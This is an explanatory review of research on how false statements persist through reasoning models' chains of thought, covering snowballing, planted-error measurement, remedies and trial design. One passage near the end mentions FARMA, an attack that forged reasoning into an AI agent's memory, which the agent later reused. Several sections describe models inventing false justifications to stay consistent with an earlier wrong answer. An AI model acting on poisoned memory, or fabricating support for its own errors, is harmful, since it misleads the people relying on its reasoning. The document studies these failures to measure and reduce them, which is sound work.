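# Reducing the persistence of hallucinations in the chain of thought of reasoning models

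## How a false statement survives through a chain of thought

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or trace, before its final answer. Given a mathematics problem, the model might restate the question, split it into parts, work through them, check a result, and drop one approach for another. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, which DeepSeek-R1 helped to establish in 2025. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example solutions, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can confirm as correct. Models trained this way write a lot of reflection, meaning text in which the model revisits or questions an earlier step ("Wait, let me check that").

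A hallucination is a statement generated by the model that is false or unsupported by the evidence it should rest on. In a chain of thought, it may be an invented fact, a misread condition or an arithmetic error. It does more damage in the middle of the chain than at the end, because later steps build on it. It can persist from step to step, even through an explicit check, and determine the final answer. Methods for reducing this persistence have a different goal from methods for making hallucinations rarer.

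A trace is text the model produced, and it may not describe the computation that led to the answer. Hu and colleagues report controlled tasks in which models reached correct answers after invalid or irrelevant traces. So even when one line appears to rest on an earlier one, the model may not have used the earlier line. To show that the earlier line caused the answer, researchers have to change it and check whether the answer changes.

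### Why an error stays in play

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and all the text so far. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. For a question *q* and a trace of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole trace is

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t \mid q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

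The tokens already written, $y_1$ to $y_{t-1}$, form the prefix. Nothing in the formula marks a token in the prefix as true or false. Ordinary generation also only adds text, so if a model writes "that was wrong", the false statement stays in the prefix along with the retraction, and both affect the tokens that follow.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) describes the onset, the step at which the first error enters. Just before it, the model's probability is spread over several candidate tokens, only some of which the facts support. The model then samples one. If the facts don't support that token, the error becomes a fixed part of the text that every later step builds on.

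Chakrabarti compared models from the Qwen3 family with a larger model as they wrote long factual answers. At the first unsupported claim, the smaller model's uncertainty about its next token jumped, then fell by half in less than one token. Its disagreement with the larger model took three to five tokens to halve. The smaller model's text therefore becomes fluent and confident again while it still relies on an unsupported claim. A claim was also 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one, and this ratio rose with model size. The effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both kinds of claim, which suggests that hard topics alone don't explain it. The mechanism should also apply to reasoning traces, but the numbers may differ because the study used factual essays.

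### One wrong remainder

To find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33, written "mod 33", we can replace each number with its own remainder, or residue, and reduce again after every multiplication. This avoids multiplying the large numbers. The residues are 1, 24, 27 and 30, and the answer is 3.

Now suppose the trace gives the first residue as 29 and does everything else correctly.

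| Step | Correct trace | First residue wrong | First line corrected, nothing redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 mod 33 | 1 | 29 | 1 |
| 1047 mod 33 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1050 mod 33 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| 1053 mod 33 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| First two residues multiplied | 1 × 24 = 24, leaves 24 | 29 × 24 = 696, leaves 3 | 3 |
| Multiplied by the third | 24 × 27 = 648, leaves 21 | 3 × 27 = 81, leaves 15 | 15 |
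| Multiplied by the fourth | 21 × 30 = 630, leaves 3 | 15 × 30 = 450, leaves 21 | 21 |

The answer is now 21, although only one of the seven lines contains a mistake of its own. The trace might well include a sentence that correctly identifies the mistake, such as "Wait, 1024 is 31 × 33 + 1, so the remainder is 1." But the answer will remain 21 unless the model also redoes the three multiplications.

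The example simplifies a real trace that Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports. The original also gave 1024 mod 33 as 29, but then got three more residues wrong, used them in the products and ended at 27. The trace comes from a set of expert-annotated traces in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging whether individual traces reflect the reasoning behind an answer. As Yu and colleagues point out, the final answer agreed with the trace. A check for consistency between the two would therefore have found nothing wrong. Someone who saw only the answer could redo the calculation and reject 27, but could not tell where the calculation should restart.

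### Premise, inference, reuse and repetition

Discussions of hallucination in reasoning often run together four things that need different repairs.

A false premise is a wrong starting point. If the trace had miscopied 1047 from the question as 1074, every later division and multiplication could still be correct. Yu and colleagues cite graph-colouring problems in which models invented connections between points and then reasoned coherently about the wrong graph. Fixing a false premise means going back to the source, which may be the question, a document or a database.

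An invalid inference is a wrong step from correct premises. For example, the trace has the right number, 1024, but divides it by 33 incorrectly and gets a remainder of 29. Correcting this error requires redoing the division, not looking up more facts.

Dependent reuse occurs when a later step relies on an earlier error of either kind. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) defines this reliance in terms of premises. A step's premises are a set of earlier steps that is sufficient to verify it, but would not be if any were removed. The paper calls a step an accumulation error if it is valid in itself but has at least one incorrect premise, and distinguishes this from a native error such as a miscalculation. In the example, the line that turns 29 × 24 into 3 is an accumulation error because its multiplication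 is correct but one of its premises is not. Linking each step to its premises turns the trace into a graph that shows which later steps a correction affects. The incorrect residue is a premise of all three products and none of the other residues, so a model that corrects it has to redo three lines and can keep three.

Repetition means only that the false statement reappears. The 29 may come up again in a trace only to be rejected, or in a summary that no later step uses. Hu and colleagues list "flaw repetition", in which a model loops through incorrect reasoning, among the typical failures of reasoning models. For Yu and colleagues, though, repetition alone does not establish reuse, and an error that is mentioned and then discarded has not propagated. The two can be hard to distinguish in practice because traces leave out prerequisites or derive the same result twice. An annotator who treats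 every neighbouring step as dependent will mistake an isolated error for propagation.

The final answer also doesn't show whether a model relied on a false statement. If the trace had given the first residue as 12, the same correct multiplications would have ended at the right answer, 3, because 12 × 24 and 1 × 24 happen to leave the same remainder. This would be dependent reuse of an error despite the right answer. *PHRBench* (2026), a benchmark that places false statements in a model's context, therefore classifies the response separately from the answer, as complying with the false statement, avoiding it without resolving it, or correcting it. Any of these can end in a right or a wrong answer. For example, a model can correct the error and then fail the problem for some other reason.

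### Snowballing

The idea that an early error leads to later ones predates today's reasoning models. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named it "hallucination snowballing" in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked in turn whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. The numbers were all prime, and the correct answer to every senator and flight question was no. A model that answered wrongly could therefore justify its answer only with a false factorisation, senator or flight, which would be easy to check.

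ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began their answers with a plain yes or no. ChatGPT averaged 40% correct and GPT-4 averaged 17%. GPT-4 once denied that 9677 is prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim from its explanations in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. When asked separately, GPT-4 no longer treated 13 as a factor of 9677.

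The model mostly avoided the error in a fresh session, where its earlier answer was absent from the context. Ignorance, the usual explanation for hallucination, can't fully account for this difference, because the same model was used in both sessions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model had over-committed to its earlier answer. Once the context contains "No" as the answer to whether 9677 is prime, a coherent continuation needs a factor, and the model supplies one.

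This evidence is limited because every claim in the second stage was false, so a bias towards answering "no" would also have raised the scores. "Is 13 a factor?" is also an easier question than "Is this number prime?" Commitment does not explain the first mistake. For that, Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical results implying, under standard conjectures, that a model of this type cannot solve hard enough cases of these problems within a single token. The first answer is therefore partly a guess, and commitment takes effect afterwards, when the model has to justify it.

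Prompting the models to reason before answering, with "Let's think step by step", sharply cut both models' error rates. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, with the error now in the reasoning. In one trace, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the nonexistent flight in the next step. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) added the open model LLaMA2-70B-chat, which identified 94% of its own false claims. They also tested composite questions, each made from three of the simple ones. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered more than half of these wrongly, and over 65% of the wrong answers snowballed.

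They suspected the training text. People revise as they write, but the finished document seldom shows it, so a model learns from text in which whatever came earlier is usually right. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, later tested a version of this idea on 14 models without reasoning training. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer:

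$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

On average, the models recovered from an error in their own text 64.5% less often than from the identical error in someone else's. This comparison is cleaner than the one with fresh sessions because the question and the error stay the same and only the speaker changes. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning data had no words of correction such as "Wait" and "However", whereas the medians in two large collections of reasoning-model traces were 30 and 170.

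But Tsui also found that models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made naturally, even when those errors were attributed to the user. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who asked pointed questions about single claims, on problems chosen to provoke a hasty answer. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that commitment is only part of why ordinary errors last. Many other errors may last because the model cannot recognise them however they are presented, and a fresh look by the same model would not be enough to catch those.

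### Five families of remedy

The persistence rate is the share of traces containing an error in which that error leads to a wrong final answer. The recovery rate is one minus this figure. A remedy for persistence has to lower the persistence rate. Proposed remedies fall into five groups.

- Clearing the context removes the failed attempt, or draft, so that the model can make a clean-slate attempt with only the question in front of it.
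- Cutting back keeps the prefix up to the onset, which in the example is everything before the line about 1024, and has the model write on from there.
- Outside checking gives a verifier, meaning any person, program or model that judges whether a step or an answer is correct, some independent evidence such as a calculation or a document against which to test intermediate claims.
- Retraining changes the model itself, through examples or rewards that favour finding an error and redoing the steps that depend on it.
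- Adjusting the computation intervenes as the model writes, by altering either the probabilities of candidate tokens, as Chakrabarti does, or the activations, which are the numbers that pass between the layers of the network.

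## How persistence is measured and what would count as a reduction

Reasoning models are usually scored by the share of final answers they get right. This share depends on how often errors enter the traces and how often they go uncorrected, so a rise in accuracy does not show that persistence has fallen.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems. An error appears in 200 of the traces, 75% of those errors persist, and the other 800 traces all end correctly. Method A halves the number of traces with an error. Method B doesn't change how many traces have an error but makes the model more likely to recover from one.

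| | Traces with an error | Persistence rate | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 200 | 75% | 150 | 85% |
| Method A | 100 | 75% | 75 | 92.5% |
| Method B | 200 | 50% | 100 | 90% |

Method A looks better, but only Method B reduced persistence. Under Method A, an error that does get in is as likely to ruin the answer as before. That matters when errors come from somewhere the method can't reach, such as a faulty search result copied into the trace. In general,

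$$P(\text{wrong})=P(\text{error})\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{error})+P(\text{no error})\,P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{no error}),$$

and the persistence rate is $P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{error})$.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar separation in a simple model of long tasks. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability *q*, while a contaminated run recovers with probability *r* or fails with probability *b*. If a contaminated run can only stay contaminated, recover or fail, it fails before recovering with probability *b*/(*b* + *r*), which does not depend on *q*. With the paper's illustrative *b* of 0.05, raising *r* from 0.05 to 0.15 cuts that probability from a half to a quarter.

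Both patterns appear in real comparisons. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models, and defines recovery as accuracy on traces with at least one detected failure. On MathVista and MMMU, two benchmarks with questions about images, the reasoning models did better by failing less often. Their logical failure rates were 32–45%, against 53–55% for the instruction-following models, while recovery was about the same. On VisualPuzzles, the reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as the others.

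Even the persistence rate can mislead if researchers score each method only on the errors that remain under it. Suppose the 200 errors above consist of 100 shallow ones, half of which persist, and 100 deep ones, all of which persist. A method that prevents only the deep errors leaves 100 errors and 50 wrong answers. Measured persistence falls from 75% to 50%, as under Method B, although the model is no better at recovering from errors. A fair comparison therefore has to test every method on the same errors.

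### Planted errors

One way to hold them fixed is to plant them. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct traces, cut each at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and altered the text at the cut, for example by inserting a false mathematical fact. The same model then continued from there eight times. If *K* of *N* continuations reach the right answer,

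$$\text{recovery after a planted error}=\frac{K}{N}.$$

One minus this share, averaged over problems, estimates the persistence rate for that kind of error. Von Recum and colleagues mostly report a threshold instead, counting a problem as "majority-robust" if *K* is at least ⌊*N*/2⌋ + 1, which is five of eight. They also define a looser standard of at least one success and a stricter one of eight out of eight.

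The score depends heavily on the threshold. If every continuation had a 60% chance of being right, a model would score about 99.9% on the loose standard, 59% on the majority standard and 2% on the strict one. At a 90% chance, it would score 99.5% on the majority standard. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on that standard even when one in ten continuations after a planted error leads to a wrong answer.

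The choice of problems limits the measure too. The study used 600 mathematics problems that all nine tested models had already solved. This makes the planted error a more likely cause of any failure, but it excludes the problems that models most often get wrong on their own. A different model wrote the false facts, so they may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes. The study also includes harmless alterations, such as a step written by another model, which help show how much of the damage comes from the interruption alone.

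A model can reach the right answer after a planted error without correcting the error. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sorted continuations by whether the model followed the error to a wrong answer, explicitly corrected it, or bypassed it by silently continuing as if it weren't there. With Gemma-2-9B-IT on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 3.9% of continuations followed the error, 1.6% corrected it and 94.5% bypassed it. Persistence was low in this test mainly because the answer did not depend on the altered line.

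The boundary between correction and bypass is also hard to draw. Among the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, the share that an AI judge labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of its instructions. Propagation was much easier to identify, and two human annotators agreed on whether it had occurred in all 500 continuations they read. Automatic scoring still mislabelled some continuations on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, because it rejected correct answers written as words or option letters. In a sample of 35 continuations scored as propagations, both annotators judged 40% to be bypasses.

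A persistence rate also depends on which errors are in its denominator. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) pairs clean and altered runs of the same multi-turn problem and tracks where they diverge. It reports that 82.9% of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared persisted to the last turn. This figure leaves out effects that never spread, so it can't serve as the persistence rate for all planted errors.

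### Natural errors

For errors that a model makes unprompted, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*, define an escape probability. They find the earliest wrong commitment in a trace, cut the trace at some point after it, and resample the rest:

$$p_{\text{escape}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{continuation } n \text{ reaches the right answer}],\qquad N=36.$$

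The error stays in the prefix, so $1-p_{\text{escape}}$ is a persistence rate for a single trace. Most of the cuts are at points where the model is already questioning the error or trying another approach, and the rest are at random later points. The estimate therefore describes the chance of escape when the model is relatively likely to reconsider.

Measuring persistence also depends on finding the error. An AI judge that was given the correct answer looked for the errors, and two human annotators reached 93% agreement when they checked 100 of its judgments. The judge looked for commitments that restrict the later reasoning, not minor arithmetic slips, so the wrong remainder in the earlier example might not have counted.

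Before training their own error detector on these data, Chen and colleagues removed inconsistent cases from the 4,680 records: 406 in which the model never corrected the error but answered correctly, and 343 in which it corrected the error but answered wrongly. Some of these were probably labelling mistakes. The filter makes sense for training a detector, but it removes the cases in which correcting the error did not coincide with getting the right answer.

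How long the model may continue also matters. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) estimates recovery from wrong intermediate answers using continuations of only 256 tokens. When the model's recent answers had all matched the current wrong one, about 10% of branches from a Qwen3 model and 5% from a DeepSeek model recovered. When fewer than half had matched, 31% and 28% recovered, respectively. More might recover with a longer continuation. The paper calls this matching "persistence", by which it means the stability of an answer, not the survival of an identified error.

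### A wrong draft in the context

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, place a complete failed attempt in the prompt and ask the model to verify it before solving the problem again. They compare the result with a clean-slate attempt:

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy}(\text{question only})-\text{accuracy}(\text{question and wrong draft}).$$

On ten competition problems, the result for the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5%. Each figure averages 16 attempts per problem.

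The gap measures the harm done by the draft, not the share of errors that persist. A problem the model would have failed anyway adds nothing to the gap, even if the model copies the draft's mistake every time. Cheng and colleagues reduce this effect by choosing problems on which strong models gave at least two right and two wrong answers. Part of the gap may also come from distraction, since a wrong draft makes the prompt longer and gives the model an extra task, and the second attempt can fail for a new reason.

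One experiment tested whether models inherited the reasoning in a draft they were shown, using the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Each solution can be written as a tree, with numbers as leaves and operations as branching points. Tree edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into another. If solutions written after seeing a draft are closer to it than solutions written without seeing it, the draft has influenced their structure. The distance does not measure correctness, since a right solution can closely resemble a wrong one. Few real tasks have solutions that a program can compare this easily.

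### One false claim after another

Chakrabarti's study of factual essays, introduced above, used a relative risk:

$$RR=\frac{P(\text{false claim}\mid\text{previous claim false})}{P(\text{false claim}\mid\text{previous claim true})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that a false claim is as likely after a true claim as after a false one. In Chakrabarti's study, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71 with model size, while the probability of a false claim after a true one fell from 0.74 to 0.29. Multiplying the ratio by this probability gives the probability of a false claim after another false one, which still fell with model size, from about 0.80 to about 0.50.

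The ratio also has a ceiling, because no probability can exceed 1. With a denominator of 0.74, it can't exceed 1.35. Part of the rise with size could therefore reflect a higher ceiling. An odds ratio, which has no such ceiling, rises from about 1.4 to 2.4 on the same numbers, so the trend doesn't seem to be only an artefact.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the ratio to reasoning steps that track the state of a problem. The error rate was 0.089 after an error and 0.031 after a correct step, a ratio of 2.87.

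Neither ratio proves that one error caused the next. Suppose half of a set of traces deal with easy problems and have a 1% error rate per step, the other half deal with hard problems and have a 9% rate, and errors within each trace are independent. The pooled ratio is still 1.7, because an error makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Chakrabarti's restriction to essays containing both true and false claims reduces this confounding but doesn't remove it. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, the error rate also grows as a trace gets longer, so errors cluster late whether or not they cause one another. The ratio also doesn't account for the final answer, so a method could lower the ratio without changing the persistence rate.

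### Accepting a correction

As the table of remainders showed, a corrected line does not guarantee a right answer. Studies that insert a correction therefore need two measures:

$$\text{acceptance}=\frac{\text{corrections the model adopts}}{\text{corrections inserted}},\qquad \text{reversal}=\frac{\text{wrong answers that become right}}{\text{wrong answers before correction}}.$$

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, inserted true statements into 40 traces that contained hallucinations. They report that the model accepted 71.83% of the edits but that only 22.5% reversed the hallucinated outcome. Yu and colleagues warn against dividing the second rate by the first to conclude that an accepted correction works 31% of the time, because the two rates come from different aggregates.

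The standards also differ in strictness. Reviewers counted a correction as adopted if the revised trace repeated it word for word or clearly integrated it. They counted a hallucination as persistent if the revised answer still contained factual errors, including new ones. In some cases the model rejected the correction and then made a different mistake, so it failed to recover even though the original error did not survive.

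A model can also complete a task without correcting the error. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery in AI agents, starts models partway through a task, after an error has occurred. In AppWorld, one of its three environments, 40 of the 84 continuations that completed the task left the original error in place. In another environment, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed the task check from between 14 and 18 of the 38 starting points in every condition, but it corrected no errors without a repair plan. Counting its completed tasks as recoveries would therefore have overstated how often it corrected the error.

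### What annotators can agree on

Escape probability, relative risk and acceptance all depend on someone judging individual steps or claims. Yu and colleagues, whose survey supplied the wrong-remainder example, propose a standard record for these judgments, with five fields and a mark for each failure as confirmed, ruled out or unknown. Two members of a laboratory independently used it to annotate 48 full traces containing 334 steps. The last column gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement.

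| Field | What the annotator looks for | The wrong-remainder trace | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | An unsupported starting point | Ruled out | 0.653 |
| Inference | An invalid step | Confirmed: 1024 mod 33 given as 29 | 0.730 |
| Reuse | A later step that depends on a confirmed error | Confirmed: the products use the wrong residues | 0.858 |
| Consistency | A final answer that contradicts the trace | Ruled out: both give 27 | 1.000 |
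| Action | A breach of a rule, fixed in advance, on when to answer, check or decline | Unknown: nobody had set a rule | None |

The perfect score for consistency rests on only four traces with a contradiction. The annotators agreed on which step contained the first error in 41 of the 48 traces, so even careful readers of a full trace sometimes disagree about where a method should cut it. They worked with traces already divided into steps, and their agreement on reuse does not validate the survey's maps of which steps depend on which.

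Yu and colleagues also grade the evidence for five hypotheses about how hallucinations arise and spread. For the hypothesis that errors are reused, they find direct evidence only in FARMA, an attack in which researchers forged reasoning, stored it in an AI agent's memory and showed that the agent used it later. This establishes that reuse can happen, but not how often models reuse their ordinary mistakes. Many other experiments plant errors and see accuracy fall, but that does not by itself show that the model's later reasoning depended on the planted error. Yu and colleagues say the missing test would plant supported, unsupported and refuted premises, vary whether the model has an independent means of repair, and measure actual reuse.

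### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Some providers show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. An outside evaluator can still check the answer when the trace is hidden. In the example of the two methods, the evaluator would count 150, 75 and 100 wrong answers but could not tell how many traces had contained an error, so the persistence rate would have no denominator. The evaluator also could not measure onset, dependent reuse or agreement between trace and answer, which Yu and colleagues insist on recording as unknown, not as zero. Nor could the evaluator plant an error in the trace or cut the trace back.

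An evaluator can check whatever a summary of the chain of thought includes, but omissions can bias the result. Suppose 200 errors lead to 150 wrong answers and 50 recoveries, and the summaries leave out every error that the model later fixed. The evaluator would find 150 errors and 150 wrong answers, and would calculate persistence as 100% when it is 75%.

The draft gap is the main exception because the wrong attempt goes into the prompt, so the measure works even when the model's new reasoning is hidden. It shows how a model handles a failed attempt it is given, but not how it handles a mistake in its own hidden trace.

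### A trial that would show a reduction

A convincing trial would use one model and one set of problems, and would start the treated and untreated runs from the same errors. With planted errors, both runs can simply continue from the same altered prefix. With natural errors, researchers would first collect traces from the untreated model, mark the onset of the error in each, and save the text up to a point after it. Continuing from these saved prefixes with and without the remedy avoids the problem of shallow and deep errors described above. A retrained model also needs to be tested on its own errors, since it may respond differently to text written by its predecessor.

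The trial needs both planted and natural errors. Planted errors have a known location and content but may be unrealistically easy to spot. Natural errors are realistic, but their labels are uncertain and they tend to occur on harder problems.

The control group should use the same amount of compute on fresh attempts. If finding and repairing errors triples the number of tokens per problem, it should be compared with a majority vote over three fresh attempts. Otherwise the remedy may look good only because it gave the model more chances. Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee equal compute. Chen and colleagues gave every method four attempts, but their restarts used 31.2% more tokens than four ordinary attempts.

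The people or programs that label errors should be independent of the remedy and should have no information about which runs received it. If the same verifier triggers the repair and scores the outcome, any mistake it makes will count as a success.

The trial also has to test whether later steps depend on the error. In the remainder problem, if the trace gives the first residue as *r* and everything else is correct, the final answer is the remainder when 3*r* is divided by 33. Planting 2 should therefore produce 6, and planting 5 should produce 15. If the answer changes this way, the model is using the planted value. If the model answers 27 both times, something else has gone wrong, and a remedy aimed at the first residue would not help.

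Researchers should also report how often a method disrupts correct reasoning. Suppose Method B lowers persistence to 50% but also interrupts some of the 800 error-free traces, changing 40 right answers to wrong ones. The model then gives 140 wrong answers in total, only 10 fewer than the original 150.

Abstentions need a separate count for a similar reason. If a third method declines to answer on half of the 200 traces with an error, chosen at random, wrong answers fall from 150 to 75, and persistence appears to drop from 75% to 37.5%. But right answers on the 200 traces also fall, from 50 to 25, so the model has recovered from fewer errors. Once a model can decline, the recovery rate is no longer one minus the persistence rate, so the trial has to report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Yu and colleagues recommend two figures for the system as a whole: coverage, the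 share of questions it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. Here coverage would fall from 100% to 90%, and selective risk from 15% to 8.3%.

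## What unaltered reasoning traces show about reflection and false claims

Researchers can also study unaltered traces to see how often models correct themselves unprompted and how often false statements accompany wrong answers. The trial above would hold the error fixed, but this approach doesn't. Much of this work is on reflection in mathematics.

### First and final answers

A model often reaches an answer well before the end of its trace, then checks it or tries another method. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this extra work changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model read each trace and listed every line that gave an answer, or a value one trivial step away from it. A program then marked these candidate answers right or wrong. The researchers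 counted the text between two successive candidates as one reflection.

Human checkers judged about 94% of 426 extracted candidates correct. This check did not cover any candidates that the extractor had missed.

More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer they started from, or with another right one. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. That share understates how often reflection corrects wrong answers, because it is a share of all reflections, and between 61% and 89% of first answers were already right.

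For persistence, the relevant figure is the share of wrong first answers that the model later fixes. The accuracies that Kang and colleagues report allow an estimate:

$$\text{net repair}=\frac{\text{final accuracy}-\text{first-answer accuracy}}{100\%-\text{first-answer accuracy}}.$$

| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Net repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
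| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |

The estimate subtracts right answers that the model changed to wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers it corrected is at least this high. Some right answers were lost this way, since final answers were less accurate than first answers in 3 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Extraction errors, however, could inflate the estimate. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate value for an answer, the trace will seem to start wrong and recover.

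An experiment with Qwen3-8B supports the estimate. When Kang and colleagues stopped the model at its first detected answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 30% fewer tokens. So reflection corrected some answers, but most wrong first answers stayed wrong.

*REIN* (2026) reports that a system trained to reflect and abstain repaired 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%).

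Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared the first solution in a trace with the later ones, using five Qwen3 and DeepSeek-distilled models and excluding cases in which both were right. Of the remaining cases, 13.0–21.2% went from right to wrong and only 0.9–7.1% from wrong to right. These figures imply that later solutions corrected 1–8% of wrong first solutions. They can't show how often a right first solution was followed by a wrong one, because they exclude the cases in which both were right.

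The two studies disagree about whether later changes tend to improve or worsen answers. For Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Kang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 67.9% for first answers to 70.8% for final ones. Jiang and colleagues counted almost three times as many changes for the worse as for the better. The difference may lie in what they compared, since a later solution can be wrong without becoming the final answer. Kang and colleagues' figures are the better guide to persistence because they use the answer the model gave, and the stopping experiment is consistent with them.

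Late reflection may change so little because much of the visible checking comes after the answer is effectively settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of the final answer after each step of a trace. This probability typically jumped to a high value well before the trace ended, often in a single step, and then stayed there.

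### Corrections before the first answer

Kang and colleagues counted only what happens after the first candidate answer. If a model in the wrong-remainder example had written "Wait, 1024 is 31 × 33 + 1" and redone the products before giving any answer, it would have corrected its mistake, but their method would have recorded only a right first answer.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to label four models' checks of intermediate results, and found that 85–95% merely confirmed the earlier result. The corrective share is still larger than Kang and colleagues found for complete answers. The 85–95% figure doesn't separate useful confirmations of right results from failures to notice wrong ones.

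In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that models correct themselves while reasoning. They split 1,260 traces into steps and linked each step to the earlier ones it drew on. The traces came from three reasoning models and two non-reasoning models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debating questions. Checks in the middle of the reasoning were about three times as common as checks of a final answer (an average of 19.1 versus 6.1 per trace).

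Most of the steps that models explicitly corrected were already valid (64%), but the share was higher among the replacements (84%). The replacements were also more likely than the originals to contribute to a correct final answer (20% against 5%). Models' comments on their own steps were similarly informative but unreliable, as 78.1% of steps with a positive comment were correct, against 45.6% of those with a negative one.

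Lee and colleagues then checked whether the invalid steps in mathematics and science contributed to the final answer. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of these steps did not connect to the final answer, often because they belonged to an approach the model had abandoned. Another 6.0% fed into a right answer, and only 14.4% fed into a wrong one.

Lee and colleagues counted steps, while the persistence rate counts traces, so this doesn't make the persistence rate 14.4%. A trace with nine wrong steps in dead ends and one in its final argument would add nine harmless errors and one harmful one to their figures, even though its answer would be wrong. Roughly 70% of the errors that did connect to a final answer led to a wrong answer.

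The links are also uncertain. A language model drew them, and its F1 score against human annotations, which accounts for both missed and spurious links, was 0.646 out of 1. A missed link can make a harmful error look unused. Lee and colleagues also found that the links in the text matched poorly with a measure of how much one step affected the model's computation of another, so an error the written argument never uses may still have influenced the answer.

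A smaller analysis also found errors that did no harm. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces, out of 237, that reached the right answer despite an error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model explicitly repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer.

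Jiang, Long, Lee and their colleagues all published in 2026, but they tested reasoning models from 2025, including Qwen3, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. The broad pattern recurs across these model families, but the rates may differ for newer models.

### Why training on more reflection raises accuracy

Models that write longer traces, with more reflection, tend to be more accurate. If reflection rarely changes an answer, their higher accuracy needs another explanation. To find one, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on traces with different amounts of reflection.

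They started with traces that ended correctly and contained the right answer more than six times. They cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers and had the model that wrote it produce a final response from each cut. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Because the traces with more reflection were longer, the sixth set covered only 3,405 questions, compared with 6,754 for the first.

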